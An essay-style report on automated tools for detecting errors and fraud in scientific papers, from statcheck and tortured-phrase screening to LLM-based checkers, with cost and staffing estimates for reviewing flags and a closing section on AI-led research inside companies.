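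To test statcheck's reliability, the team compared it with an earlier manual check of 49 articles. The program read 67.5% of the results that people had found and missed most of those in tables. It flagged 56 results as inconsistent. Eleven of them gave a p-value of exactly .000, which is impossible but harmless, and about 11 others were correct p-values that the authors had adjusted for multiple tests. A reader would want to know about the remaining flags, which number about 34, or 61%.

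Adjusted p-values became the main source of complaints about statcheck. A researcher who runs three tests might multiply each p-value by three to allow for the greater chance of a fluke, so that .02 becomes .06. If the paper reports .06, statcheck still calculates .02 and reports a gross inconsistency. A paper that wrongly skipped the adjustment would pass. Thomas Schmidt, a psychologist at the Technical University of Kaiserslautern, criticized statcheck for this in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016).

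Nuijten and colleagues thought such adjustments were too rare to distort their totals, since only 96 of the articles mentioned Bonferroni, the best-known method. They may be right about the totals, but researchers who routinely make these adjustments still get most of the false alarms.

### The 2016 reports on PubPeer

Chris Hartgerink, a PhD student at Tilburg University and one of Nuijten's coauthors, then applied statcheck to a larger collection of 167,318 articles. It extracted 688,112 results from 50,845 of them, as Hartgerink describes in *688,112 statistical results*. Wiley and Elsevier blocked the automated downloads, so the collection left out their journals.

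According to Motherboard, Hartgerink posted the results on PubPeer on August 23, 2016. Every article whose results the program could read was to get its own report, even if the program had found nothing wrong, and PubPeer emailed the authors.

Dorothy Bishop received two of these emails and was irritated that one was about a paper with no errors. The other paper was missing a number in the degrees of freedom, but its p-values appeared to be right. Bishop told Retraction Watch, in *Here's why more than 50,000 psychology studies are about to have PubPeer entries*, that the process would be fine if the program were accurate 99% of the time, but not 90%, because many authors would waste time checking sound papers. Hartgerink replied that readers also benefit from learning that a paper passed, and that people should always check a flag by hand before acting on it.

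The German Psychological Society objected formally in October, in *Statcheck scans full-text articles for statistical errors and publishes the results on pubpeer* (2016). It complained that authors could not verify or answer a report before it appeared, and that a false alarm was hard to remove from PubPeer afterwards. It argued that the researcher's reputation would already have been damaged by then. The Society wanted nobody to use Statcheck in articles or public posts until its error rates were clear.

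statcheck's developers answered in *Response to Statement by the Executive Board of the German Psychological Society* (2016) that they had already measured its accuracy against the manual check. They also defended public discussion on the grounds that their private letters to authors about errors had not led to any documented corrections. In a separate response, Hartgerink (2016) noted that authors could reply on PubPeer. One team had learned from its report that it had given the wrong degrees of freedom and made a typing error, and a member of the team called the report a "great service".

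The point about private letters is a strong argument for publishing confirmed errors, and it fits Brookes's finding that journals acted on far more of the papers whose problems were public. But Hartgerink had published unconfirmed errors. By late October, Hartgerink was rescanning the articles with a newer version of the checker, because the first version had mistaken one test statistic for another in 151 of them.

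A reader of Retraction Watch's article had suggested scanning 1,000 papers first, fixing any bugs the authors found, and then scanning a larger batch. This bug would have affected about three of the first 1,000 papers, so the authors might well have caught it before the program misread many more.

At the earlier study's rate of one in eight, more than 6,000 of the 50,845 articles would have a gross inconsistency. It is unclear how many of these articles were later corrected by their journals.

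### Moving statcheck to before publication

Some journals now run statcheck before publishing a paper, when errors are still easy to correct. PsychOpen, a publisher of psychology journals, has run it on all accepted research articles since the start of 2017 and asks authors to fix any inconsistencies before publication.

*Implementing Statcheck During Peer Review Is Related to a Steep Decline in Statistical-Reporting Inconsistencies* compared two journals that adopted statcheck with two similar ones that didn't, using more than 7,000 articles. Inconsistencies fell considerably faster at the journals that adopted it. The comparison wasn't randomized, so those journals may also have become stricter in other ways.

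In *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker for statistical results*, Böschen (2024) tested the program on 187 short strings of text. Small departures from the standard format, such as a semicolon in place of a comma or an effect size before the p-value, made it skip a result without warning. Böschen advises against using statcheck at all and recommends more flexible tools, including Böschen's own.

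A program that misses many errors can still help with those it finds, as long as nobody treats a clean report as proof that the statistics are right. Language models may also solve the formatting problem. In a student thesis, Pleunes found that an AI-powered version of statcheck worked well enough for practical use.

### The Problematic Paper Screener

The Problematic Paper Screener searches published papers for signs of fraud. It is best known for finding "tortured phrases", such as "bosom peril" for breast cancer and "kidney disappointment", presumably for kidney failure. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, launched it in 2021 with two colleagues.

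The Screener searches Dimensions, a database of scholarly papers, for known tortured phrases. It goes through 130 million papers every week, according to The Conversation's *Problematic Paper Screener* (2025). A single match can be legitimate. "Surface region", a tortured version of "surface area", appeared in 42,500 papers by September 2025, as Nina Notman reported in Chemistry World, and some of their authors probably meant a region of a surface. The public list therefore includes only papers with at least five of the phrases or one unmistakable one, such as "sign to clamor" for "signal-to-noise". These make up 3% of all papers with a match, according to the Screener's *'Tortured Phrases' Detector* page.

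Volunteers then read the papers on the list and post on PubPeer if they confirm a problem, but they have not kept up. *The 'Problematic Paper Screener' automatically selects suspect publications for post-publication (re)assessment* (Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, 2022) listed 2,088 suspected papers, of which people had confirmed 744 as problematic and 1,344 were still waiting to be checked. By early 2025, the tortured-phrase detector alone had flagged 18,582 papers, according to *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences* (Clausse, Badalova and colleagues, 2025).

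Journals had retracted about 2,900 of those papers, or 16%. That share is low given how visible the evidence is, though publishers may not have heard about papers that no volunteer had read. Bishop, writing as deevybee, thinks publishers hesitate because they fear lawsuits and reputational damage, and because each retraction takes a lot of work. Notman credits the Screener's volunteers with more than 3,000 retractions by the fall of 2025. Some of those papers might have been retracted anyway, since many of the flagged articles came from Hindawi, which was retracting paper-mill articles by the thousand.

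The Screener makes mistakes. In *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector* (2025), Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues compared it with a new program that searches the full text directly. They checked 200 results by hand and counted 48 false positives, which they traced to faulty search queries and the database's handling of special characters and figures. Another 52 were misses, partly because the new program skipped figures, tables and references. In the remaining 100, both programs had found a phrase from the list in the same article. A person still has to judge whether such a phrase is a sign of fraud. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025), a paper about tortured phrases, quotes so many of them that its author expected the Screener to flag it and a human reader to clear it.

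The method also becomes less reliable in new fields. Clausse, Badalova and colleagues looked for abbreviations that don't match the words before them, such as "World Exchange Association (WTO)". In a social science archive of 87,233 documents, the program found 9,322 apparent cases. The team checked 5,048, and most were false alarms. Many were names of foreign institutions, such as France's National Centre for Scientific Research, whose abbreviation, CNRS, follows the French word order. The search found only five more problematic documents.

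Tortured phrases are likely to become rarer in new papers, because they come from tools that replace words one at a time, and a language model can rewrite a paragraph in normal scientific English. The Screener will probably be more useful for cleaning up the papers of the early 2020s than for catching AI-produced ones.

### Reused images

Image-checking software looks for the kind of duplication that Bik and colleagues searched for by eye. It typically picks out distinctive points in each picture and looks for the same arrangement elsewhere in the paper or in a database of published images, so it can recognize a copy that someone has rotated or cropped.

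A match between two pictures is harder to interpret than a wrong p-value. Identical pictures are acceptable if they show the same experiment, so a person has to read the captions and often the methods. The software will also find no match if an AI system has generated a new picture of an experiment that never took place.

Frontiers, an open-access publisher, uses a simpler image check. Marie Soulière, the publisher's head of editorial ethics, told Notman that its staff trained a face-recognition algorithm to find faces, tattoos and other details for which a paper may need a patient's consent. The program only has to flag these details so that an editor can ask whether the patient agreed.

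### Language models that look for any objective mistake

*To Err Is Human*, released in December 2025, describes a much broader scan of 2,500 published papers, chosen at random from two leading AI conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and the journal TMLR. GPT-5 listed the objective mistakes in each paper, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and numbers that differ between the text and a table. A second pass with the same model removed suspected false alarms and marked any mistake that could change a result or mislead a reader. The whole process cost less than $0.50 per paper.

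| Venue | Papers | Flagged mistakes per paper, earliest year | Flagged mistakes per paper, 2025 | Papers with a potentially substantive mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 1,600 | 4.1 (2018) | 5.2 | 23.8% |
| NeurIPS | 500 | 3.8 (2021) | 5.9 | 30.8% |
| TMLR | 400 | 5.0 (2022–23) | 5.5 | 36.0% |

The checker flagged at least one possible mistake in 99.2% of the papers and an average of 4.7 per paper. More than half were mathematical. If its 83% precision and 60% detection rate in tests held for all 2,500 papers, it flagged about 3.9 real mistakes per paper and missed about 2.6. This is a rough estimate, partly because the experts who measured the precision looked only at papers in which the checker had flagged something potentially substantive.

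The rise over time is also uncertain. Papers have become longer, and NeurIPS did not require authors to include appendices in the main file until 2024. But the number of flagged mistakes in NeurIPS papers also rose when the checker read only the first ten pages. The 83% covers all years together, so a change in the false alarm rate could still explain part of the increase.

Some of the confirmed mistakes were serious. In a 2020 ICLR paper, an invalid step undermined three of the four main theoretical results. Another paper described a dataset as 100 times larger than it was. Many of the false alarms came from the software that converted the PDFs to text. In one case, the software dropped a square root sign, and the checker reported an error in a formula that was correct in the original.

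The checker also proposed 207 fixes for 240 confirmed mistakes, and the researchers judged 157 of the fixes correct. This could speed up corrections, since an author would often only have to approve a change. But about a quarter of the fixes were wrong or inadequate, so a journal could not safely apply them automatically.

Two other projects use language models in a similar way. The Black Spatula Project takes its name from a 2024 study of flame retardants in black plastic kitchen utensils that gave 60 times 7,000 as 42,000 instead of 420,000. The mistake made people's exposure look ten times closer to the safety limit than it was. Volunteers started the project to look for similar errors in other papers. YesNoError, a startup, later ran its own scans and posted flagged papers on its website. Both projects have the same problem with false alarms, which do more harm when a flag is published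 before a person has checked it.

### Publishers' own screening

Publishers mostly use automated checks to keep bad papers from being published. The STM Integrity Hub, a shared platform run by a publishers' association, had 15 checks when Notman described it in 2025. More than 30 publishers used it, and it screened over 125,000 manuscripts a month. One check looks for manuscripts that authors have sent to several journals at once, because an editor at one publisher can't see what was submitted to others. Publishers estimate that about half of these duplicate submissions come from paper mills.

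Other tools check whether an author's email address and affiliation are real, whether the references exist and fit the topic, and whether the authors have had papers retracted before. Clear Skies' Papermill Alarm combines such signals into one score. Adam Day, who runs the company, says about one in 50 papers shows patterns typical of paper mills. He sells a tool for finding such papers, and outsiders can't easily test his estimate because companies keep the details of their methods secret so that paper mills can't evade detection.

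These tools leave the decision to editors, who can reject a manuscript, investigate it or send it to reviewers. A false alarm at this stage usually takes some of the editor's time and delays the author, whereas one about a published paper could lead to a public dispute.

Automated screening can work very well against crude fakes, such as the nonsense computer science papers that the program SCIgen generates. *Decontamination of the scientific literature* (2022) reports that arXiv, which automatically analyzes the text of submissions, had mistakenly accepted only one SCIgen paper. Cabanac and colleagues found 264 in the published literature.

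Some publishers now use the same kind of evidence against papers already in print. The Screener's list of users includes ACM, Elsevier, IEEE, Springer Nature and Wiley, though it doesn't always show whether they check manuscripts, published papers or both. The list cites retraction notices from several other publishers, starting in October 2021 at EDP Sciences, August 2022 at IOP Publishing, May 2025 at PLOS and December 2025 at AIP Publishing. Publishers' integrity managers had earlier asked the Screener's creators to train their staff and explain how to use the code.

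### Narrow checks and broad judgments

Automated checks are easiest to run on huge numbers of papers when the question is narrow and has a definite answer, such as whether a p-value follows from the test statistic or whether a paper contains the phrase "bosom peril". Anyone can confirm the answer in a minute, but deciding what it means for the paper takes longer. When statcheck finds a mismatch, for instance, it is often impossible to tell which reported number is wrong without the raw data, so only the authors can correct it.

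The GRIM test is a simple calculation that checks whether a reported average is possible. If 20 people each give a whole-number answer, the average must be a multiple of 0.05, so 3.47 can't be right. Pleunes's AI version of this test missed many cases. The average, the number of people and the type of answer were often in different parts of the paper, and the model had difficulty determining whether the test applied.

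Judging a mistake's importance is harder still to automate. In *To Err Is Human*, the checker marked 76 of the 263 confirmed mistakes as substantive and the experts marked 86, but they agreed on only 62. An editor who relied on the checker to pick out the important mistakes would have missed 24 that the experts considered substantive, though the experts also disagreed with one another.

Authors who complain about machine reports mostly object that nobody made these judgments before the report went public. The Screener's volunteers make them first, which spares innocent authors but creates a backlog. *To Err Is Human* avoids accusing anyone by paraphrasing its examples and giving only the venue, year and topic. By its figures, about 680 of the 2,500 papers have a potentially substantive mistake, but readers of those papers get no warning. The code is public, so anyone could repeat the scan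 for at most $1,250 and post every flag without checking it.

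## Whether checking can keep pace with the number of papers

A program can scan a paper for less than a dollar, but a person still has to decide whether each problem it flags is real. The number of papers is also rising fast, largely because of AI.

### The rise in submissions

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The monthly total took about eight years to double and then only about two years to double again. In arXiv's AI category, submissions grew more than sixfold in those two years, as Avasthi (2026) points out.

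Boboris explains that one person could write papers only so fast, so arXiv's volunteer moderators only had to restrain the few submitters who far exceeded that practical limit. AI tools have removed the limit. Moderators now see more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more authors who split one study into several papers, as Gault (2026) reported for the news site 404 Media. The September submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets, and good papers can wait days or weeks for a moderator.

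On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools. In May, arXiv had announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers showed clear signs of unchecked AI-generated text, such as invented references. Integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

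Submissions still reached a record 42,152 in October, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Jones, 2026). Adjusted for October's extra day, they rose only about 1% from September, compared with average growth of nearly 3% a month over the previous two years. One month of data is not enough to tell whether the cap is working.

The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns. But Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a fairly small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. Limiting those authors could free much of that time even if the total number of submissions barely changes.

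Avasthi objects that arXiv is letting volunteers' free time determine how much science enters the record. A researcher who uses AI agents well might produce more than two good papers a month, and even rejected submissions count toward the limit. This is a real drawback, but without a limit, low-quality papers delay everyone whose work is queued behind them.

Submissions to journals and conferences show similar growth. Three leading AI conferences received 23,838 submissions in 2023 and 45,354 in 2025, and Jayaram and colleagues estimate almost 74,000 for 2026. *Flooded Zones Part 1* (2026), a blog post about the effects of AI-written material, quotes a study which found that submissions to the management journal Organization Science rose 42% after ChatGPT's release. By February 2026, most of the journal's submissions were written with some use of AI. The study also found that submissions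 written with heavy AI use tended to be harder to read, which adds to the work of checking each paper.

### How much people can check

PubPeer has received half a million comments over 14 years, an average of about 3,000 a month. At 3.5 comments per paper, that covers roughly 850 papers a month, though the current figure is probably higher because use of the site has grown. But PubMed alone adds about 125,000 papers a month, based on Bradford's 2020 figure of more than 1.5 million a year.

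The capacity of editors and integrity teams is harder to measure, but the number of retractions gives some idea of it. In October 2026, arXiv received about as many submissions every five days as there are retraction notices in RetractBASE for all of 2025. Most papers don't need to be retracted, so the gap doesn't show that journals are failing, but they have never investigated anywhere near as many papers as authors now produce.

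Retractions have at least grown faster than the literature, by 22% a year between 2000 and 2022 compared with 6% for publications, according to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*. But suspected fraud has grown faster still. Richardson (2025), who helped assemble a large collection of suspected paper-mill articles, reports that the annual number of these articles doubled every 1.5 years, while the numbers of retracted papers and of papers with PubPeer comments each doubled every three to four years.

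Suppose paper mills publish 1,000 articles in one year and journals retract 500 of them. Six years later, at those growth rates, the mills would publish 16,000 and journals would retract at most 2,000, so the share retracted would fall from a half to an eighth or less. Luis Amaral, one of Richardson's coauthors, compared the work to "emptying an overflowing bathtub with a spoon" in Retraction Watch's *Fighting coordinated publication fraud*.

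The real trend is less certain than this example. Researchers have no standard definition of a paper mill, and Richardson warns that the collection is biased toward certain fields and years. Some of its growth may also be due to better detection. But the data predate the recent surge in AI-produced papers, so they probably don't overstate the current problem.

Producing a bad paper now takes much less time than checking one. *Flooded Zones Part 1* recounts how Raphael Wimmer, a researcher at the University of Regensburg, used an OpenAI writing tool to write up an experiment he had never performed in 54 seconds. Paul Ginsparg, a co-founder of arXiv, says that moderators often can't recognize such papers from the abstract, or even by skimming the full text. The Institute for Replication's teams spent an average of 13 days on each paper they checked.

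### How a backlog grows

When reports arrive faster than people can handle them, the backlog grows for as long as the imbalance lasts:

growth of backlog per month = new reports per month − reports handled per month

Suppose a team can handle 1,000 reports a month and receives 1,200. Although it handles five-sixths of what it receives, its backlog grows by 200 a month and reaches 12,000 after five years. If the team takes the reports in order, a new one then has to wait a year, and the wait keeps getting longer.

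Temporary help doesn't solve the problem. If the team doubled in size, it would clear the 12,000 reports in 15 months, but the backlog would start growing again as soon as the extra people left. And if the number of reports doubled in two years, as arXiv's submissions have, while the team stayed at its original size, the monthly shortfall would grow from 200 to 1,400 in that time.

Few journals have a visible queue of 12,000 reports, because much of the backlog is unanswered complaints and flagged papers that no volunteer has read, including many on the Problematic Paper Screener's list.

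### How many people it would take

A rough calculation shows how much work an AI checker could create for people. The following inputs are assumptions:

- A preprint server receives 40,000 papers a month.
- 5% of them (2,000) have a serious flaw.
- An AI checker flags 60% of the flawed papers and wrongly flags 5% of the other 38,000.
- A person needs two hours to decide whether a flag is right.
- A full-time employee works 160 hours a month.

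Each month, the checker correctly flags 1,200 papers and wrongly flags 1,900, so its precision is 39%. Checking all 3,100 flags takes 6,200 hours, the work of about 39 full-time people. They would confirm flaws in 1,200 papers, and the checker would miss another 800 flawed papers.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Correct flags | False flags | Precision | Full-time people |
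|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,200 | 1,900 | 39% | 39 |
| 1% of papers are flawed | 240 | 1,980 | 11% | 28 |
| Checker finds 90% of flawed papers | 1,800 | 1,900 | 49% | 46 |
| Checker wrongly flags 1% of sound papers | 1,200 | 380 | 76% | 20 |
| Checker wrongly flags 20% of sound papers | 1,200 | 7,600 | 14% | 110 |
| Each flag takes 20 hours | 1,200 | 1,900 | 39% | 388 |

Precision depends mostly on how many papers are flawed and how often the checker wrongly flags a sound one. Raising the detection rate improves precision less and adds work.

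The number of people needed depends most on how long it takes to check each flag. Eliminating false alarms would reduce that number only from 39 to 15, because someone would still have to confirm the 1,200 correct flags. An expert might confirm a sign error in ten minutes, but if every flag needed the 13 days that the Institute for Replication's teams spent on a paper, the server would need about 2,000 people.

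The assumed number of flags may also be too low. *To Err Is Human* describes a scan in which an AI checker flagged a potentially substantive mistake in 27% of papers from AI conferences and a journal. At that rate, it would flag nearly 11,000 of the 40,000 papers, and checking those flags would take 136 people. Many of the flags would be correct, so the share of papers with a serious flaw may well be above 5%, depending on what counts as serious.

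If each employee cost $100,000 a year, the original 39 would cost $325,000 a month. Scanning the month's papers at $0.50 each would add $20,000. The total is less than $9 per paper, which seems affordable, but arXiv currently relies on volunteers for moderation. A number theorist also can't judge a flag on a paper about galaxies, so arXiv would probably have to pay many part-time experts.

### Whether AI could settle the flags too

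The calculation supports the argument that automation only moves the bottleneck from finding errors to deciding whether the reported errors are real. Jayaram and colleagues see the same risk in peer review, where a reviewer who uses AI may end up checking the AI's criticisms instead of the paper.

An AI checker could reduce this work by giving evidence that is quick to verify. If it flags a theorem as false and supplies a counterexample, an expert can test the counterexample without reading the whole proof. If it flags a table that doesn't match the data, it can include the code that shows the difference. Cutting the average time per flag from two hours to 30 minutes would reduce the number of people needed from 39 to about 10, a bigger cut than eliminating every false alarm would achieve.

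The authors could also settle many of the flags themselves. In the Institute for Replication's project, the authors and the checking team still disagreed about only 23% of papers. If that share held for the 3,100 flagged papers, outside experts would have to decide roughly 700 cases, which would take nine people. But those authors had written their own code, and nearly all of them replied. A person who submitted an AI system's output without understanding it might not know whether a flag was right, and might accept a mistaken one or dispute a correct one.

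A more ambitious option is to let AI systems judge papers. Jayaram and colleagues imagine a repository in which an AI agent reviews each paper several times, the authors answer point by point, and papers that survive many rounds get a high confidence rating. They note that human decisions are inconsistent too. In 2021, the AI conference NeurIPS sent 10% of its submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on 23% of them, compared with the 35% expected if papers had been chosen at random.

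That experiment tested acceptance decisions, which depend partly on taste. People may agree more often about whether an equation is wrong. A wrong confidence rating from an AI system would probably do little damage, because readers could ignore it. A public notice that a named scientist's paper is unreliable could do much more damage. Statcheck's reports on PubPeer drew a formal complaint even though they contained no accusation of misconduct. It makes sense to automate the ratings first and keep people in charge of the notices.

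### Whether AI checkers miss the errors that AI authors make

If an AI system makes a conceptual error, a checker built on the same or a similar model may make the same error and miss the mistake. Measured detection rates come mostly from papers by people, so they could overstate how well a checker would do on AI-produced papers.

AI already writes both papers and peer reviews. According to an analysis quoted in *Flooded Zones Part 1*, 21% of the reviews for a leading machine learning conference were entirely AI-generated, and 9% of the submitted papers consisted mostly of AI-generated text.

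The evidence on shared blind spots is indirect. In Litvak's test, the AI systems often missed different errors, but the few errors they all missed were deletions. This suggests that they are all weak at detecting missing information. A direct test would compare how often a checker finds mistakes made by its own model, by other models and by people.

The problem gets worse if authors use the same checker before they submit. Suppose everyone submitting one of the 2,000 flawed papers runs it and fixes whatever it finds. At a 60% detection rate, 800 papers are still flawed, and the server will find few of them if it runs the same checker, which has already missed their flaws. A second checker that also finds 60% of flawed papers, but whose misses are unrelated to the first one's, would find 480. Even then, its precision would be only about 20%, because fewer of the papers it checked would be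 flawed.

This is a good reason to use checks that work in different ways. A database search for a cited paper, a rerun of the code and a formal proof do not depend on whether a language model understands the argument. Experts in the field are also likely to notice different things.

Jayaram and colleagues add that authors may learn to write papers that satisfy a known checker, so its detection rate could fall over time.

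### Checking the papers that people use

Many papers have little influence, so their errors do little harm. Hanson told Bradford that many biomedical papers never needed to be published, such as those written only to qualify for a degree. He compared the effort to retract every bad article to whack-a-mole with a molehill "the size of Mount Everest". This suggests prioritizing which papers to check by how people use them and what would happen if they were wrong.

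This could save a lot of work. In the authorship-selling network that McIntosh studied, clinical guidelines cited only 12 of the nearly 2,000 publications. A team that cared most about harm to patients could have started with those 12.

Suppose that only 5% of the 40,000 monthly papers, or 2,000, ever support a guideline, a policy or another important decision. With the other assumptions unchanged, the checker would flag 155 of them, and two people could handle the flags. Alternatively, 19 people, half the staff in the original example, could spend 20 hours on each flag, ten times as long as in that example.

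The case for this approach is clearest in medicine. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* describes how a fabricated trial can enter a meta-analysis, distort its result and then influence the treatment a guideline recommends. The people who write meta-analyses and guidelines already choose which trials to include, so they could have each trial checked before relying on it.

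Citations may take years to accumulate, so a team that waited until a paper had 100 citations would often check it too late. The team would do better to check a paper the first time someone proposes to use it for something important.

A paper that nobody reads can also have an effect as part of a large group. One formulaic study of a nutrient and a disease may have little influence, but a meta-analysis could combine 20 of them. An AI system that summarizes a field may draw on papers that no person has read. In mathematics, an obscure lemma can support a famous theorem. Checkers would therefore need to follow these connections as well as citations in guidelines. They should also check a small random sample of the remaining papers to estimate how many important errors this approach misses.

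### Checks before release

Checking a paper before it becomes public avoids much of the adjudication, because the authors decide which warnings are right and fix the errors without a formal notice. Google's Paper Assistant Tool checked more than 4,700 papers before the deadlines of two computer science conferences. In a survey, 31% of the machine learning authors who responded had run new experiments because of the tool's comments. Vijay Vazirani, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, said the tool found a "subtle though fatal bug" in an algorithm in time to fix it.

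This approach also shifts some of the work of checking to authors. *Flooded Zones Part 1* describes a principle from computer network design: a system is vulnerable if making a request takes less effort than answering it, so making a request should take at least as much. A preprint server could apply this principle by requiring authors to run a checker and answer each serious warning before a moderator looks at the paper.

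A dishonest author could have an AI system write the answers, so a moderator might get a longer submission that is no more reliable. Jayaram and colleagues also warn that AI tools can remove a paper's obvious faults and make it look better than it is. Reviewers would then have to work harder to find deeper problems. Checks before release are likely to prevent many honest errors, but they can't replace later scrutiny.

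### Required data, code and formal proofs

If journals required authors to submit their data and code, AI agents could rerun many analyses for a few dollars each. This would mostly help catch honest mistakes. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* warns that paper mills exploit open datasets to fabricate articles, and that AI systems trained on open data can generate realistic results for experiments that never happened. An agent that reran an analysis on fabricated data would get the published results, so the rerun would not reveal the fraud.

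Requiring data and code is still worthwhile because it helps others find honest mistakes and makes invented data easier to investigate. For work done entirely on a computer, a journal could also ask for the full record of each run, which is harder to fake than a final table. For laboratory work, someone may have to inspect the original instrument files or notebooks.

Formal proof is the strongest remedy where it applies, because it leaves people only the statement and its assumptions to check. It would also help stop one mistake from spreading through later papers. Leslie Ann Goldberg, head of computer science at Oxford, warned in a statement quoted in a reader's comment on *Flooded Zones Part 1* that incorrect AI-generated drafts are easy to produce and that new results may build on them.

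Requiring a formal proof for every AI-produced theorem would be reasonable for companies that release hundreds of results at once, as OpenAI did in October, but a heavy burden for a mathematician without access to a powerful AI system. It also wouldn't help check most scientific research, since a formal proof can't show that a drug works or that a survey used the right questions.

### Paying people to find errors

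ERROR, a program based at the University of Bern, pays reviewers to look for mistakes in influential published papers and pays more if they find serious ones. By contrast, the awards from the Center for Scientific Integrity and the PubPeer Foundation go to people who have already done this work for free.

Paying for reviews works best with a way of choosing which papers to review. If a thorough review cost $1,000, reviewing all 40,000 papers each month would cost $40 million. Reviewing only the 2,000 papers in the earlier example that support important decisions would cost $2 million, and reviewing only the 155 of those that an AI checker flagged would cost $155,000.

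A reward for every reported error would encourage people to submit weak reports, which AI makes easy to produce in bulk. A fixed fee for a careful review, with a bonus only for confirmed errors, would reduce that incentive and also pay reviewers who found nothing wrong.

### Duties for publishers

Some journals already check papers they have published. *An extra pair of eyes* (van Diest, Seifert and van der Heyden, 2025) describes how a pharmacology journal that had published many fraudulent papers studied its own retraction notices and then monitored its published articles. This uncovered problems with the papers' images and reported physiology.

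Publishers could be required to do this routinely, to answer credible complaints by a deadline and to mark a paper while a case is open. COPE can't enforce such rules, but funders and indexes have some leverage. Clarivate, for example, removed Bioengineered from Web of Science.

If publishers don't hire more people, a deadline could lead them to dismiss complaints, because that would be the easiest way to meet it. A deadline would also be harder to apply to arXiv, which relies on volunteer moderators and doesn't claim to have reviewed its papers. Requiring only a visible warning while a complaint is unresolved would take less work and would help readers long before the final decision.

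Machine-readable notices, another inexpensive improvement, record a paper's status in a standard format so that software can warn anyone who tries to cite a retracted paper. AI systems need such data because, as Thelwall found, models without web access recognize few retracted articles. An AI research system could look up the status of every source before using it. This wouldn't find new errors, but it would make each correction more useful.

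### Reducing the number of papers

Hanson thinks removing the incentives to publish so much would do more good than pursuing individual papers. He suggests that funders stop paying for articles in special issues, which often publish low-quality work. They could also award grants by lottery or let applicants submit only a short account of the papers they consider their best. Oransky similarly wants universities and funders to stop judging researchers by publication metrics.

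These changes would reduce the work at every later step and remove much of the reason to buy a paper or have an AI system write a weak one. They are slow, though, because they depend on thousands of universities and funders. They would also have little effect on a company that releases AI-produced research to show what its models can do.

### Research that companies keep to themselves

Post-publication checks can't cover unpublished research. AI companies use much of their own research internally, to build and test new models. Industry produced more than 90% of notable AI models in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and the companies behind several of the largest models no longer disclose their training code or dataset sizes.

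Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from about 1% earlier in the year. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

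Anthropic screens every action before an agent carries it out and blocked about one in 47,000. Screening can stop an agent from doing something unauthorized, but it doesn't show whether the agent's conclusions are correct, since the agent could follow every rule and still misread an experiment.

Some mistakes in internal research will come to light when a new training method doesn't improve the model. An error in a safety test is more worrying. If the test wrongly shows that a model is safe, the company may release it, and its everyday performance may not reveal the mistake. A company can also act on an internal result the same day, which leaves little time for anyone to correct it.

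Outsiders can examine this research only if the company gives them access. From August to October 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, studied the pace of AI development at Anthropic using internal data and staff interviews, according to the website Globaia. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. These evaluators could check important findings before the company relies on them. But a few teams could read only a small part of what 30,000 agents produce, and they would need the same tools for deciding what to check as people who examine published papers.
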